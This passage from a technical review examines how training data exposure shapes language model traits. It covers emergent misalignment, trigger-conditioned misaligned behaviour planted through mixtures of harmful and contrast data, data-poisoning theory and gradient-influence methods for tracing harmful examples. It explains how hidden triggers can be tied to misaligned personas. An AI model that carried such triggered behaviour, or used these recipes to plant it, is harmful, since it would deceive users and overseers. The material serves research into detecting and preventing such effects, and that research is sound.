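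The early comments changed the model's values more. The model that had them from the start followed the principles better and ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas that the training data hadn't covered. The model that got them late ranked learning and creativity highest, as did the models without any comments. But the late comments made the model at least as good at refusing harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards. The two models ended up with different traits even though their document count, token share and repetition count were the same.

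This seems to contradict the success of the late dose in *Alignment Pretraining*, but the two experiments taught good behavior in different ways. Tice and colleagues' texts showed AI systems making choices much like those in the test, while the comments applied general principles to all sorts of documents. A model may take longer to learn to apply such principles to new dilemmas. In an earlier pair of runs, with a smaller model and a fifth of the text, Minder and colleagues found that early comments gave an advantage of only about 4 points on the dilemmas, compared with 19 in the main runs.

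The format of the text also changes the dose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents about compassion for animals with question-and-answer pairs of similar content. The model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens in the documents but only 0.19 million in the pairs, because training applied the loss only to the pairs' answers. If the documents teach more compassion, the reason could be their format or their dose, which was 27 times as large.

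### How many bad examples make a model bad

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It makes choosing a unit of exposure especially awkward, because the training examples that cause the broad trait look nothing like the answers that reveal it.

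Studies usually measure exposure as the fraction of training examples that are incorrect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used training sets of 6,000 examples and varied how many were incorrect. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were incorrect for health advice and 75% for code. Since the total never changed, these results could equally mean that the model needed 1,500 incorrect examples for health advice and 4,500 for code.

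The threshold also depended on whether the researchers measured the model's answers or its internal activity. When 5% of the examples were incorrect, the answers still showed no misalignment, but a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona" was already stronger.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt can matter more than the amount of insecure code in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

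| Test | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | up to 90% | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| With the formatting instruction | 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the formatting instruction | 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Models trained on 90% bad data showed almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. With the instruction, some misalignment appeared at only 5% bad data, and raising the share from 20% to 90% added less than 3 points in GPT-4o. The harmless conversations seem to have taught the models when to behave badly, rather than to avoid it altogether.

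The average also hides odd results for single questions. A share of insecure code that is too small to have a clear effect on one question can be larger than the share that produces the most misaligned answers on another. When the researchers offered to grant the model one wish, the rate of misaligned answers was highest at an intermediate share and then fell as the share grew. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference between the peak and the trough was larger than chance would explain.

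### Why general damage need not grow with the square of the share

Some traits, such as the preference in *Phantom Transfer*, depend on the share of relevant examples in the training data rather than their number. The broadest effect bad data can have is to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and there is a theory of this effect.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures the damage by the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

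Δ = (perplexity after training on the corrupted mix / perplexity after clean training) − 1

If a fraction ε of the training tokens is corrupted, a simple argument predicts that Δ grows with ε². Take a model with one parameter *θ*. Suppose its loss is *θ*²/2 on clean text, which is lowest at *θ* = 0, and (*θ* − 1)²/2 on corrupted text, which is lowest at *θ* = 1. Training minimizes the mixture

(1 − ε) · *θ*²/2 + ε · (*θ* − 1)²/2

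which is lowest at *θ* = ε. The parameter has moved in proportion to the share of corrupted text, but the clean loss has risen only to ε²/2, because a loss curve is flat at its lowest point. Doubling the share from 1% to 2% quadruples the damage, from 0.00005 to 0.0002.

The same argument works with any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth and clean training has reached a proper minimum. Then

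Δ ≈ (ε²/2) · *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*GH*⁻¹*g*

Here *g* is the difference between the gradients on corrupted and clean text, *H* is the curvature of the training loss, and *G* is the curvature of the loss on clean test text. Smoothness allows only whole powers of ε, and the first power vanishes because the minimum is flat.

Real training runs don't follow this law. The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, corrupting the data with random gibberish or answers that switch to French. The damage fitted Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*, but the exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. Something must therefore break the smoothness assumption.

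The proposed explanation is that clean text contains rare but important examples, and that learning stops short of the rarest. Suppose there is a cutoff τ beyond which the model ignores extreme examples. A higher cutoff loses less of the clean information, so that error shrinks as τ^−β. But it also gives corrupted examples more influence, and that error grows as ε · τ^γ. The two are equal when τ is ε^−1/(β+γ). Both errors are then proportional to ε^β/(β+γ), and since the loss grows with the square of the error,

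*a* = 2β/(β + γ)

The exponent is 1 when β = γ = 1, and 1.5 when β = 3 and γ = 1. It approaches 2 only when β is very large, meaning that rare examples hardly matter.

In a language model, the length of training could act as the cutoff. The model learns easy patterns first and rare ones later, while the corrupted text also gains influence over time. This part of the theory is more speculative because the two errors balance only if the run is about the right length, which *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* assumes rather than shows.

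The exponent strongly affects any estimate of damage at a low share that is extrapolated from a high one. Suppose 1% corrupted text raises perplexity by 2%. At a share of 0.01%, the increase would be 0.0002% with an exponent of 2, 0.02% with an exponent of 1, and 0.2% with an exponent of 0.5. In the simplified model that the researchers solved exactly, the same data can give an exponent of 1 or 0.5, depending on whether there is a lot of clean data for each parameter.

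The theory doesn't help decide between count and share, because it starts from a loss that includes the share but not the count. Since the measured exponent changes during training, two runs with the same share but different lengths can have different amounts of damage.

### When harmless examples create a trait

Using any of these units means assuming that unrelated or harmless data can at most weaken a trait. The German experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* already contradicted this, but none of its training examples visibly showed the trait. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with examples whose connection to the trait is easier to see.

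Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from an 1838 book, such as "Arctic Yager". Each request began with the name Michael. After training on 600 such examples, the model answered general questions from Michael like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a current name, the rate rose to 71.9%. It stayed low for questions from James and Alice.

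The rates are too high because the language model that graded the answers was lenient. A human rater checked 220 answers that the grader had counted as 19th-century, all from a second model, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. But the grader's leniency can't account for a ninefold increase.

Both runs had the same number of archaic examples, but their share of the data fell from 100% to 2.9%. With the training set fixed at 5,000 examples, the persona was strongest when archaic names made up 2% to 15% of the data, with average rates of 39% to 61%. It was nearly absent, at 5% or less, when archaic names made up none of the data or at least 60% of it.

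One might still suspect the number of training steps, since the larger set takes longer to train on. A simpler experiment rules this out by using the same number of steps in every run. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also contained 2,000 correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The question was whether the network would also call these other digits 7 when they had the patch. In some runs the researchers added 9,000 images of 0 to 4 without that patch and with the right labels:

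| | Without added images | With 9,000 added images |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled images | 500 | 500 |
| Their share of the training set | 20% | 4.3% |
| Times training used each one | about 38 | about 8 |
| Steps that included at least one | 1,500 | about 1,410 |
| Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network called 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect becomes six times as large even though every measure of the dose stays the same or falls. Counting only the mislabeled images cannot predict this increase, whether the unit is images, shares, repetitions or steps.

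Without the added images, the network also called 83.5% of the *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 a 7. This suggests that it hadn't learned to connect the label with the patch, since every 0 to 4 in its latest training data had been labeled 7. In the added images, 0s without the patch were labeled 0, which left the patch as the explanation for the label 7. Adding 9,000 more correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the extra images had to show the same digits as the mislabeled ones. We can call such examples contrast data, because they share the task with the trait examples but lack both the trigger and the trait.

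### Dividing the credit

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients. Let *t* be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, such as naming birds, and *g* the part it attributes to the trigger, such as the name Michael. With *n*ₚ trait examples and *n*꜀ contrast examples, training minimizes

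*n*ₚ · (1 − *t* − *g*)² + *q* · *n*꜀ · *t*² + *a* · *t*² + *c* · *g*²

The first term asks *t* and *g* to add up to the full trait on the trait examples. The second asks for no trait on the contrast examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for data that differs only in lacking the trigger and trait. The last two terms are the penalties. The task shapes the whole request and answer while the trigger is only a name, so the penalty *a* is much smaller than *c*. A question from Michael about something else contains the trigger but not the task, so the model shows the trait to the extent of *g*. Solving for it gives

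*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

The researchers use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 trait examples and perfectly matched contrast data (*q* = 1), the credit divides as follows:

| Contrast examples | Credit to the task, *t* | Credit to the trigger, *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

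Without contrast data, the model associates the trait with the task, because that is easier to learn. Raising the number of trait examples to 100,000 would leave *g* at 0.03. Each contrast example makes the trait harder to associate with the task, so the model associates it more with the trigger. Unrelated data (*q* = 0) has no effect, and 10,000 loosely matched examples with *q* = 0.1 have the same effect as 1,000 perfectly matched ones. The number of trait examples determines the maximum *g*, which is 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), or 0.77 here.

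The formula also produces the peak at an intermediate share. In a training set of 30,000 examples with *q* = 1, *g* is 0.17 when 1% are trait examples, 0.83 at 50%, and 0.03 at 100%. The peak is at a share of about √*q*/(1 + √*q*), so it moves to lower shares when the contrast data matches less well.

Several tests support the explanation. When 200 archaic names were mixed with 4,800 contrast examples, the persona rate was 60% if the contrast examples gave modern names for the same birds, but 40% if they gave names from the old book that are still in use. When the contrast examples were general instructions instead of bird names, the persona almost never appeared. Clarke and colleagues also measured how far training had moved the internal state of models from the German experiment towards answering in German. Training on 100,000 trait examples alone moved it slightly, both for Michael and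 for other names. Training on 5,000 of the same examples plus contrast data moved it six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

But the formula can't be used to calculate how much data a model needs to learn a trait. It predicts that trait examples alone never work, yet a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 of them. It also predicts that more of both kinds of data always helps. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, however, a model gave misaligned answers to Michael 70% of the time after training on about 4,700 trait examples and 95,000 contrast examples, but only 26% of the time after training on 150,000 of each. The formula also leaves out the optimizer, which affects the result. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, the model never learned to answer in German.

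Contrast data also isn't always necessary to create a broad trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and it gave misaligned answers to 19 to 25% of general questions. Adding 30,000 harmless examples brought this down to between 3 and 6%, about the rate of the untrained model, which is consistent with ordinary dilution. But when a special instruction accompanied the bad advice in training, the mixed model gave misaligned answers about half the time when that instruction was present. As with the birds, the harmless data tied the trait to the trigger, but here the financial advice was strong enough to create the trait by itself.

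*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a case in which harmless data had little effect. A model trained only on bad medical advice with a trigger was misaligned in 22.8% of answers with the trigger and in none without it. As the researchers raised the proportion of harmless data from 0% to "100%", the rate with the trigger fell slowly to 18.5%. The "100%" presumably means as many harmless examples as harmful ones, since a training set with no harmful examples would be unlikely to cause this misalignment.

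How strongly the examples show the trait, how closely the contrast data matches them and which prompts the test uses can all change the result, so a useful report of exposure to a trait has to include these details along with the number of examples. Even such a report would miss differences in how individual examples affect the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples from a training set lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples the researchers removed.

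## Gradient influence: weighing each example by its effect

Gradient influence weights each training example by its estimated effect on a chosen output, instead of counting all examples equally. There are two basic ways to calculate the weights. TracIn follows the model through training and attributes each change to the examples used in that step. The influence function starts from the finished model and estimates how it would differ without one of its training examples. The two methods can give very different weights to repeated texts.

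### From one training step to a score

Suppose a model with parameters *θ* takes one gradient step on a training text *z*, with learning rate *η*. The step moves the parameters by −*η* · ∇*L*(*z*), where ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. We want to know what this does to the loss on another text, *z*′, which we can call the test text. For a small step, the change in a loss is its gradient times the change in the parameters:

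change in *L*(*z*′) ≈ −*η* · ∇*L*(*z*′) · ∇*L*(*z*)

The product of the two gradients is a dot product, which multiplies them parameter by parameter and adds the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient on the test text is (2, 1). A training text with gradient (3, −1) has a dot product of 6 − 1 = 5, so one training step on it at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the test loss by about 0.05. A training text with gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −1, so the same step raises the test loss by about 0.01.

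Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this into a score for the whole run. They reverse the sign, so that a positive number means a helpful example, and add up all the steps *t* that used *z*:

TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σ *η*ₜ · ∇*L*(*z*′, *θ*ₜ) · ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*ₜ)

In the ideal version, which uses the actual change in loss at each step instead of the approximation, the scores of all training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. If a model learns a fact and later forgets it, the exposures to that fact keep their full positive scores, and the examples that displaced it get negative scores. Measuring what the model retained therefore requires summing the scores over all the data, because the positive scores alone also count what it later forgot.

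The exact accounting works only if each step uses a single example. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this unrealistic because training would be far too slow. With a batch of *B* examples, the step follows their average gradient, and TracIn gives each example 1/*B* of its dot product. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, and Garima and colleagues note that it should change for other optimizers.

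### The same fact five times

A model with one parameter shows how an example's weight changes as the model learns. The parameter is the log-odds of a fact, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model completes the fact correctly. The log-odds start at −4, so *p* starts at 1.8%. The loss is −log *p*, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds is −(1 − *p*). With a learning rate of 1, each exposure adds 1 − *p* to the log-odds. The training and test texts are the same, so TracIn's estimate for each step is (1 − *p*)².

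| Exposure | Probability before | Gain in log probability | TracIn estimate | Gain in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 11.3% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 23.6% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 39.8% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 14.9 |

The fifth exposure to the same text raises log probability by only a third as much as the first. The five exposures add 3.42 in total, and another five would add 0.43, because the gradient shrinks as *p* rises.

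TracIn slightly overestimates every gain in this example because the steps are much larger than in real training. In a small network that recognizes digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss at each step. The gain per copy can also start to decline much later than in this example. Banaei and colleagues saw no drop up to 32 copies of a paper.

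### Removing an example from a finished model

The influence function comes from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to neural networks. It estimates the effect of leaving out one example without training the model again. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *θ̂* the parameters that minimize their average loss. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
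2. Give one example *z* a little extra weight *ε*. The minimum moves by some small amount Δ, and the gradient of the reweighted loss must be zero at the new minimum.
3. Near the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is about *H*Δ. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how strongly the loss curves in each direction. The condition becomes *H*Δ + *ε* · ∇*L*(*z*) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −*ε* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
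4. Leaving out *z* is the same as setting *ε* to −1/*N*. Multiplying the resulting Δ by the gradient on the test text gives the change in the test loss.

The result is

rise in *L*(*z*′) without *z* ≈ (1/*N*) · ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Apart from the factor in front, this is TracIn's dot product with *H*⁻¹ in the middle. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training data. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one parameter and 1 along another, and both gradients are (1, 1). The plain dot product is 2, with half from each parameter. With the inverse Hessian it is 1/100 + 1 = 1.01, almost all of it from the second parameter. Moving the first parameter would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, so one example can hardly change it.

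Koh and Liang show what goes wrong without this correction in a simple classifier that separates images of 1s from images of 7s. Many of the training 7s look so different from a given test image of a 7 that they lower the model's confidence that it is a 7. The plain dot product still scores every training 7 as helpful, because no pixel has a negative value.

The influence function can badly underestimate the effect of repeated texts. In the one-parameter example, the loss from removing one of the five exposures is 0.32. Five times 0.32 is 1.6, less than half of what the five exposures contributed together. Garima and colleagues make the same objection, pointing out that deleting one of several copies may change nothing even when the copies matter a lot as a group.

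The derivation also requires a minimum, and researchers stop training large models long before they reach one. The example has no minimum at all, since the log-odds could rise forever. Researchers use the final parameters anyway and replace *H* with a related matrix, adding a small constant λ, called damping, to its diagonal so that they can always invert it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the score then estimates something different, namely how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to fit *z* a little better while its parameters and its outputs on other data were kept close to their current values.

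### What the approximations cost

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid this by calculating only the product of *H*⁻¹ and the test gradient. They approximate this product in repeated steps. Each step takes about as long as computing a gradient, and large models can need thousands of them. The same product is used for every training text, so each text then needs only its own gradient and one dot product.

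Grosse and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with an approximation called EK-FAC and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million parameters, so its exact curvature matrix would have about 4 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC instead stores about 336 million numbers, a little over five times the number of parameters in the layer. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues also used only the parameters in one type of layer, which holds most of the model's parameters.

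Computing the gradients of every training text in a pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every test text. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. First, they examined only the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the test text, which misses any influence between texts that use different words. Second, they compressed the gradients of many test texts, kept them all in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. They used the second shortcut to scan at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or roughly 5 billion tokens, which is still only part of the corpus.

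TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) also compresses the training gradients. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, which turns millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. It then treats the network as a linear classifier with these short vectors as inputs, because statisticians have a good formula for estimating the effect of removing one example from such a classifier, and averages the results over a handful of separately trained models. In the paper's tests, TRAK was 100 to 1,000 times faster than an equally accurate method that trains thousands of models on different subsets of the data. However, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that if the compressed vectors have too few dimensions, the scores of influential examples can shrink until they no longer stand out from those of unrelated ones.

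Neither EK-FAC nor TRAK takes account of when the model saw a text. Unrolled methods do, by tracing the effect of each use through every later step. The contribution of *z* to the final parameters is approximately

−Σ (*η*ₖ/*B*) · (*I* − *η*_last · *H*_last) ⋯ (*I* − *η*ₖ₊₁ · *H*ₖ₊₁) · ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*ₖ)

The sum has one term for every step *k* that used *z*. *I* is the identity matrix, and each bracket carries the effect through one later step, usually shrinking it. A text used ten times gets ten terms, each with its own learning rate and amount of forgetting. Unlike the influence function, the formula doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, and it can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

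It does require the parameters at every step. One of Hubble's shorter runs trains a model of 8 billion parameters for 48,000 steps, so saving every step at two bytes per parameter would take 768 terabytes. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, propose a version called SOURCE that needs far fewer checkpoints. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature stay statistically the same within each. Six checkpoints were enough in their experiments.

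Another method measures how training on an output changes the model's loss on each training text, which avoids computing gradients for the training texts. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take a text the model has generated and train the model on it for ten steps, once to make the text more probable and once to make it less probable. They then compare the loss of each training text under the two altered models. They assume that influence is mutual, so they treat the training texts whose loss differs most between the two models as the ones that contributed most to the output.

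| Method | Models it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn with checkpoints | several from one run | a gradient for each training text at each checkpoint |
| Influence function with repeated steps | the final one | up to thousands of gradient-sized computations per test text, then a gradient for each training text |
| EK-FAC | the final one | fitting the curvature once, then a gradient for each training text, shared among test texts |
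| TRAK | a handful, trained separately | the extra training runs, and a gradient for each training text in each model |
| Full unrolling | one for every step | storage |
| SOURCE | about six checkpoints | curvature and training gradients for each segment |
| Reversed training | the final one | a short training run in each direction per test text, then two loss computations for each training text |

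### Count and share as special cases

The simpler units follow from these formulas if all the weights are equal. Suppose every relevant document has the same dot product *c* with the test gradient whenever training uses it, and the learning rate *η* and batch size *B* never change. TracIn then gives each use the same weight, *η* · *c*/*B*, so the sum is proportional to the number of uses. Counting documents is therefore the right method if every document has an equal effect, training uses each one equally often, and the effect lasts to the end of training.

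A document's gradient is the sum of the gradients from its tokens. If every relevant token has the same effect, their total effect is proportional to the number of relevant tokens, and so to their share of all tokens when runs are the same length.

The influence function contains the factor 1/*N*, so with equal weights, removing *n* of *N* examples changes the result in proportion to their share, *n*/*N*. Adding unrelated examples of the same kind raises *N* without changing *n*, which weakens the effect of removing them. TracIn instead reduces to a count, and the unrolled formula explains the difference.

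Take a single direction in which the loss has constant curvature *h*, and spread *n* examples with equal gradients evenly over a run of *T* steps, with *N* = *B* · *T* examples in all. Each later step shrinks what an example left behind by a factor of 1 − *η* · *h*. Adding up what remains at the end gives a total proportional to

(*n*/*N*) · (1 − *e*^(−*η* · *h* · *T*)) / *h*

If *η* · *h* · *T* is small, the total is close to *n* · *η*/*B*, which is a count. If *η* · *h* · *T* is large, the total is close to (*n*/*N*)/*h*, which is a share multiplied by the inverse curvature, as in the influence function.

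Exponential fading produced the same transition in the earlier calculation, but here the memory is 1/(*η* · *h*) steps. Because *h* differs between directions, this suggests that count and share can both apply within one model. A nonsense trigger appears in no other text, so *h* should be small in the directions that store it, and its effect would follow the count. Invented biographies use parameters that the model also uses for other text, so their effect would follow the share. This explanation would fit the experiments on triggers and biographies, but it is a guess, since nobody measured the curvature in them.

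### Choices that change the score

Unlike a count, an influence score depends on which output the researcher chooses as the target. In the one-parameter example, the first exposure adds the most log probability, but the fourth adds the most probability, 16.3 percentage points compared with 2.9 for the first. The value of repeating the fact therefore falls quickly if the researcher uses log probability, but if they use probability, it rises until the model gives the fact about a 50% chance.

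Grosse and colleagues measure each training text's influence on the log probability of a whole answer, given the question. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by *e*, or about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare in their largest model, and no text scored above 1 for any of the eight answers they plotted. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many texts rather than a few.

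Researchers can also split the score among the tokens of a training text, but the parts are hard to interpret. The gradient at one token reflects the tokens before and after it, so if the model gathers a sentence's meaning at a comma, the comma could receive the credit for that sentence. The credit is also shifted back by one token, so in the phrase "President George Washington", the credit for teaching the model to predict "George" goes to "President".

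Nearly all methods score a group of texts by adding up the individual scores, as Park and colleagues point out. A few texts can dominate this sum for reasons unrelated to the target. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that unusual examples with very large gradients get inflated TracIn scores. Garima and colleagues had this problem with texts that their classifier got wrong. These texts appeared as strong influences on many different test texts, so the researchers removed them from their lists.

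The sign of a score also matters. Two texts with scores of +0.5 and −0.5 have a net influence of zero, but both affected the model. In a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. If most sequences push the answer slightly up or down at random, this total includes the small upward pushes but not the downward ones that largely cancel them, so influence may be more concentrated than the figures suggest. Berdoz and colleagues discard the sign, so their score can identify texts strongly connected to an output but can't show whether those texts made it more likely.

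The choice of checkpoint can matter even more. In the one-parameter example, the final model gives a probability of 54.7% and a TracIn estimate of 0.21 per exposure. Over five exposures that comes to 1.03, less than a third of the 3.42 that the model gained. Using only the final checkpoint underestimates the effect of training on whatever the model has learned best, because little gradient is left. Garima and colleagues therefore recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and warn that the last one alone can give noisy results. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that any selection of checkpoints may reduce accuracy, since the model changes between them.

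The score for a fine-tuning example can also reflect what the model learned before fine-tuning. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) averages the scores over several checkpoints and subtracts the score from the model before fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues studied answers from a fine-tuned assistant but calculated influence only in pretrained models, so their scores concern how such an answer became possible, not why the assistant gave it.

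### Targeting a concept inside the model

None of these targets suits a broad trait, which has no single correct output. A researcher could pick one malicious answer as the target, but the highest scores then often go to texts that merely share its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, published in February 2026, target a concept inside the model instead. They start from a direction *v* in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", which a simple classifier can find. The strength of the concept for a prompt *x* is *v* · *a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the activity in one layer. Apart from the sign, the influence of a training text is then

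∇(*v* · *a*(*x*))ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Changing only the target can change which training texts rank as most influential. In one test, a model gave a violent answer to a question about revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. When the target was the answer itself, the most influential texts had themes such as legal terms, tax relief and food. When the target was the concept, the themes were oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

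The calculation takes about as long as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues derive two shortcuts by replacing the matrices in the formula with identity matrices and simplifying further. "Projection difference" measures how much further a training answer lies along *v* than the model's own answer does. "Vector filter" measures only how far the training answer lies along *v*. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to fit the curvature, while projection difference took 142 seconds and vector filter took 57.

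To compare the methods, the researchers took four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by each method, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained the model. Concept influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. For insecure code, the model scored about 1 out of 100 for evil after training on the full set, and about ten times that after training on only the most influential examples. The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test, but vector filter sometimes failed completely on a set of mathematical mistakes, which don't look evil.

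Vector filter no longer strictly measures influence. It uses no gradients, so it can give a high score to an example from which the model has nothing left to learn. It is closer to a document count weighted by how strongly each document shows the trait. This was enough to filter a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on the whole collection raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

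## Does gradient influence predict what training does?

An influence score predicts how a model would have turned out if its training had been slightly different, so researchers can check it by changing the training. Whether the predictions hold depends a good deal on what researchers change and how they measure the result.

### How to test a score

The most direct test is a counterfactual run, in which researchers remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain the model, and compare the actual change in its output with the predicted change. They also retrain with the same number of random examples removed instead, because removing any data changes a model a little. The test is very noisy for single examples, because changing only the model's random starting values can affect the output more than removing one example does.

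The linear datamodeling score uses many runs instead. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, such as half of it each time. For every subset, they add up the scores of the examples it contains and use the sum as the prediction. Suppose a training set has four texts, A, B, C and D, with scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1 for a certain answer. There are six ways to pick two of them:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Log probability of the answer after training | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
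|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | −2.2 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 6 | −2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 4 | −2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| B, C | 3 | −3.1 | 4 | 4 |
| B, D | 1 | −3.4 | 5 | 5 |
| C, D | 0 | −3.9 | 6 | 6 |

A and B do worse together than predicted, perhaps because B mostly repeats A. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between prediction and result,

1 − 6 · Σ*d*² / (*m*³ − *m*)

where *m* is the number of subsets and *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a subset. Here it is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Researchers average it over many test outputs.

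Multiplying all the influence scores by ten would leave the result at 0.94, so a high value doesn't show that the scores have the right size. A random half of the data also contains about half of any large group of similar documents. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the whole group is missing.

A test that takes less compute is to plant examples whose relevance is known, such as harmful answers in a harmless dataset, and count how many get top scores. This measures relevance rather than effect on the model, since a text can resemble an output without having contributed to it.

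### The question influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions agree well with retraining for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but often poorly for neural networks. They traced the disagreement to five sources:

1. Retraining starts from new random parameters, while the influence function describes a small move away from the finished ones. A network has many good solutions, so the two can end up in different places.
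2. Damping, the constant that makes the curvature matrix invertible, also holds the parameters close to their current values.
3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of what changes in retraining is simply the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula treats the model's response as linear.
5. Software solves the formula only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement. The last two, which are the only real errors of calculation, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment, which differs from what retraining measures. They argue that this estimate is still useful for finding influential or mislabeled examples. On the third point they prefer it to retraining, because someone studying an example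 isn't interested in the effect of extra training.

This is a good defense of the method, but it doesn't help much with exposure. Someone who wants to know what a model would have learned without certain documents needs to know the result of a different training run, and the method may predict that result poorly even if it measures something else accurately.

### Planted examples in fine-tuning

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported a discouraging early result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned chat models on 20 harmful answers mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the top-scoring example for a new harmful answer was one of the 20. For Llama 2, three gradient methods were right 93 to 95% of the time when half of the examples were harmful, 29 to 53% when a quarter were, and at most 7.3% when 8% were. At that lowest share, picking at random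 would be right 8% of the time, and two of the methods were right less than 1% of the time, so they must have systematically ranked harmless examples higher. Comparing the model's internal activity on the training example and the new answer was right about 98% of the time at every share.

Li and colleagues blamed errors in approximating the curvature, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not change behavior. But their test favors methods that measure similarity. All the harmful examples resemble a harmful test prompt, so a method can score perfectly without measuring any effect.

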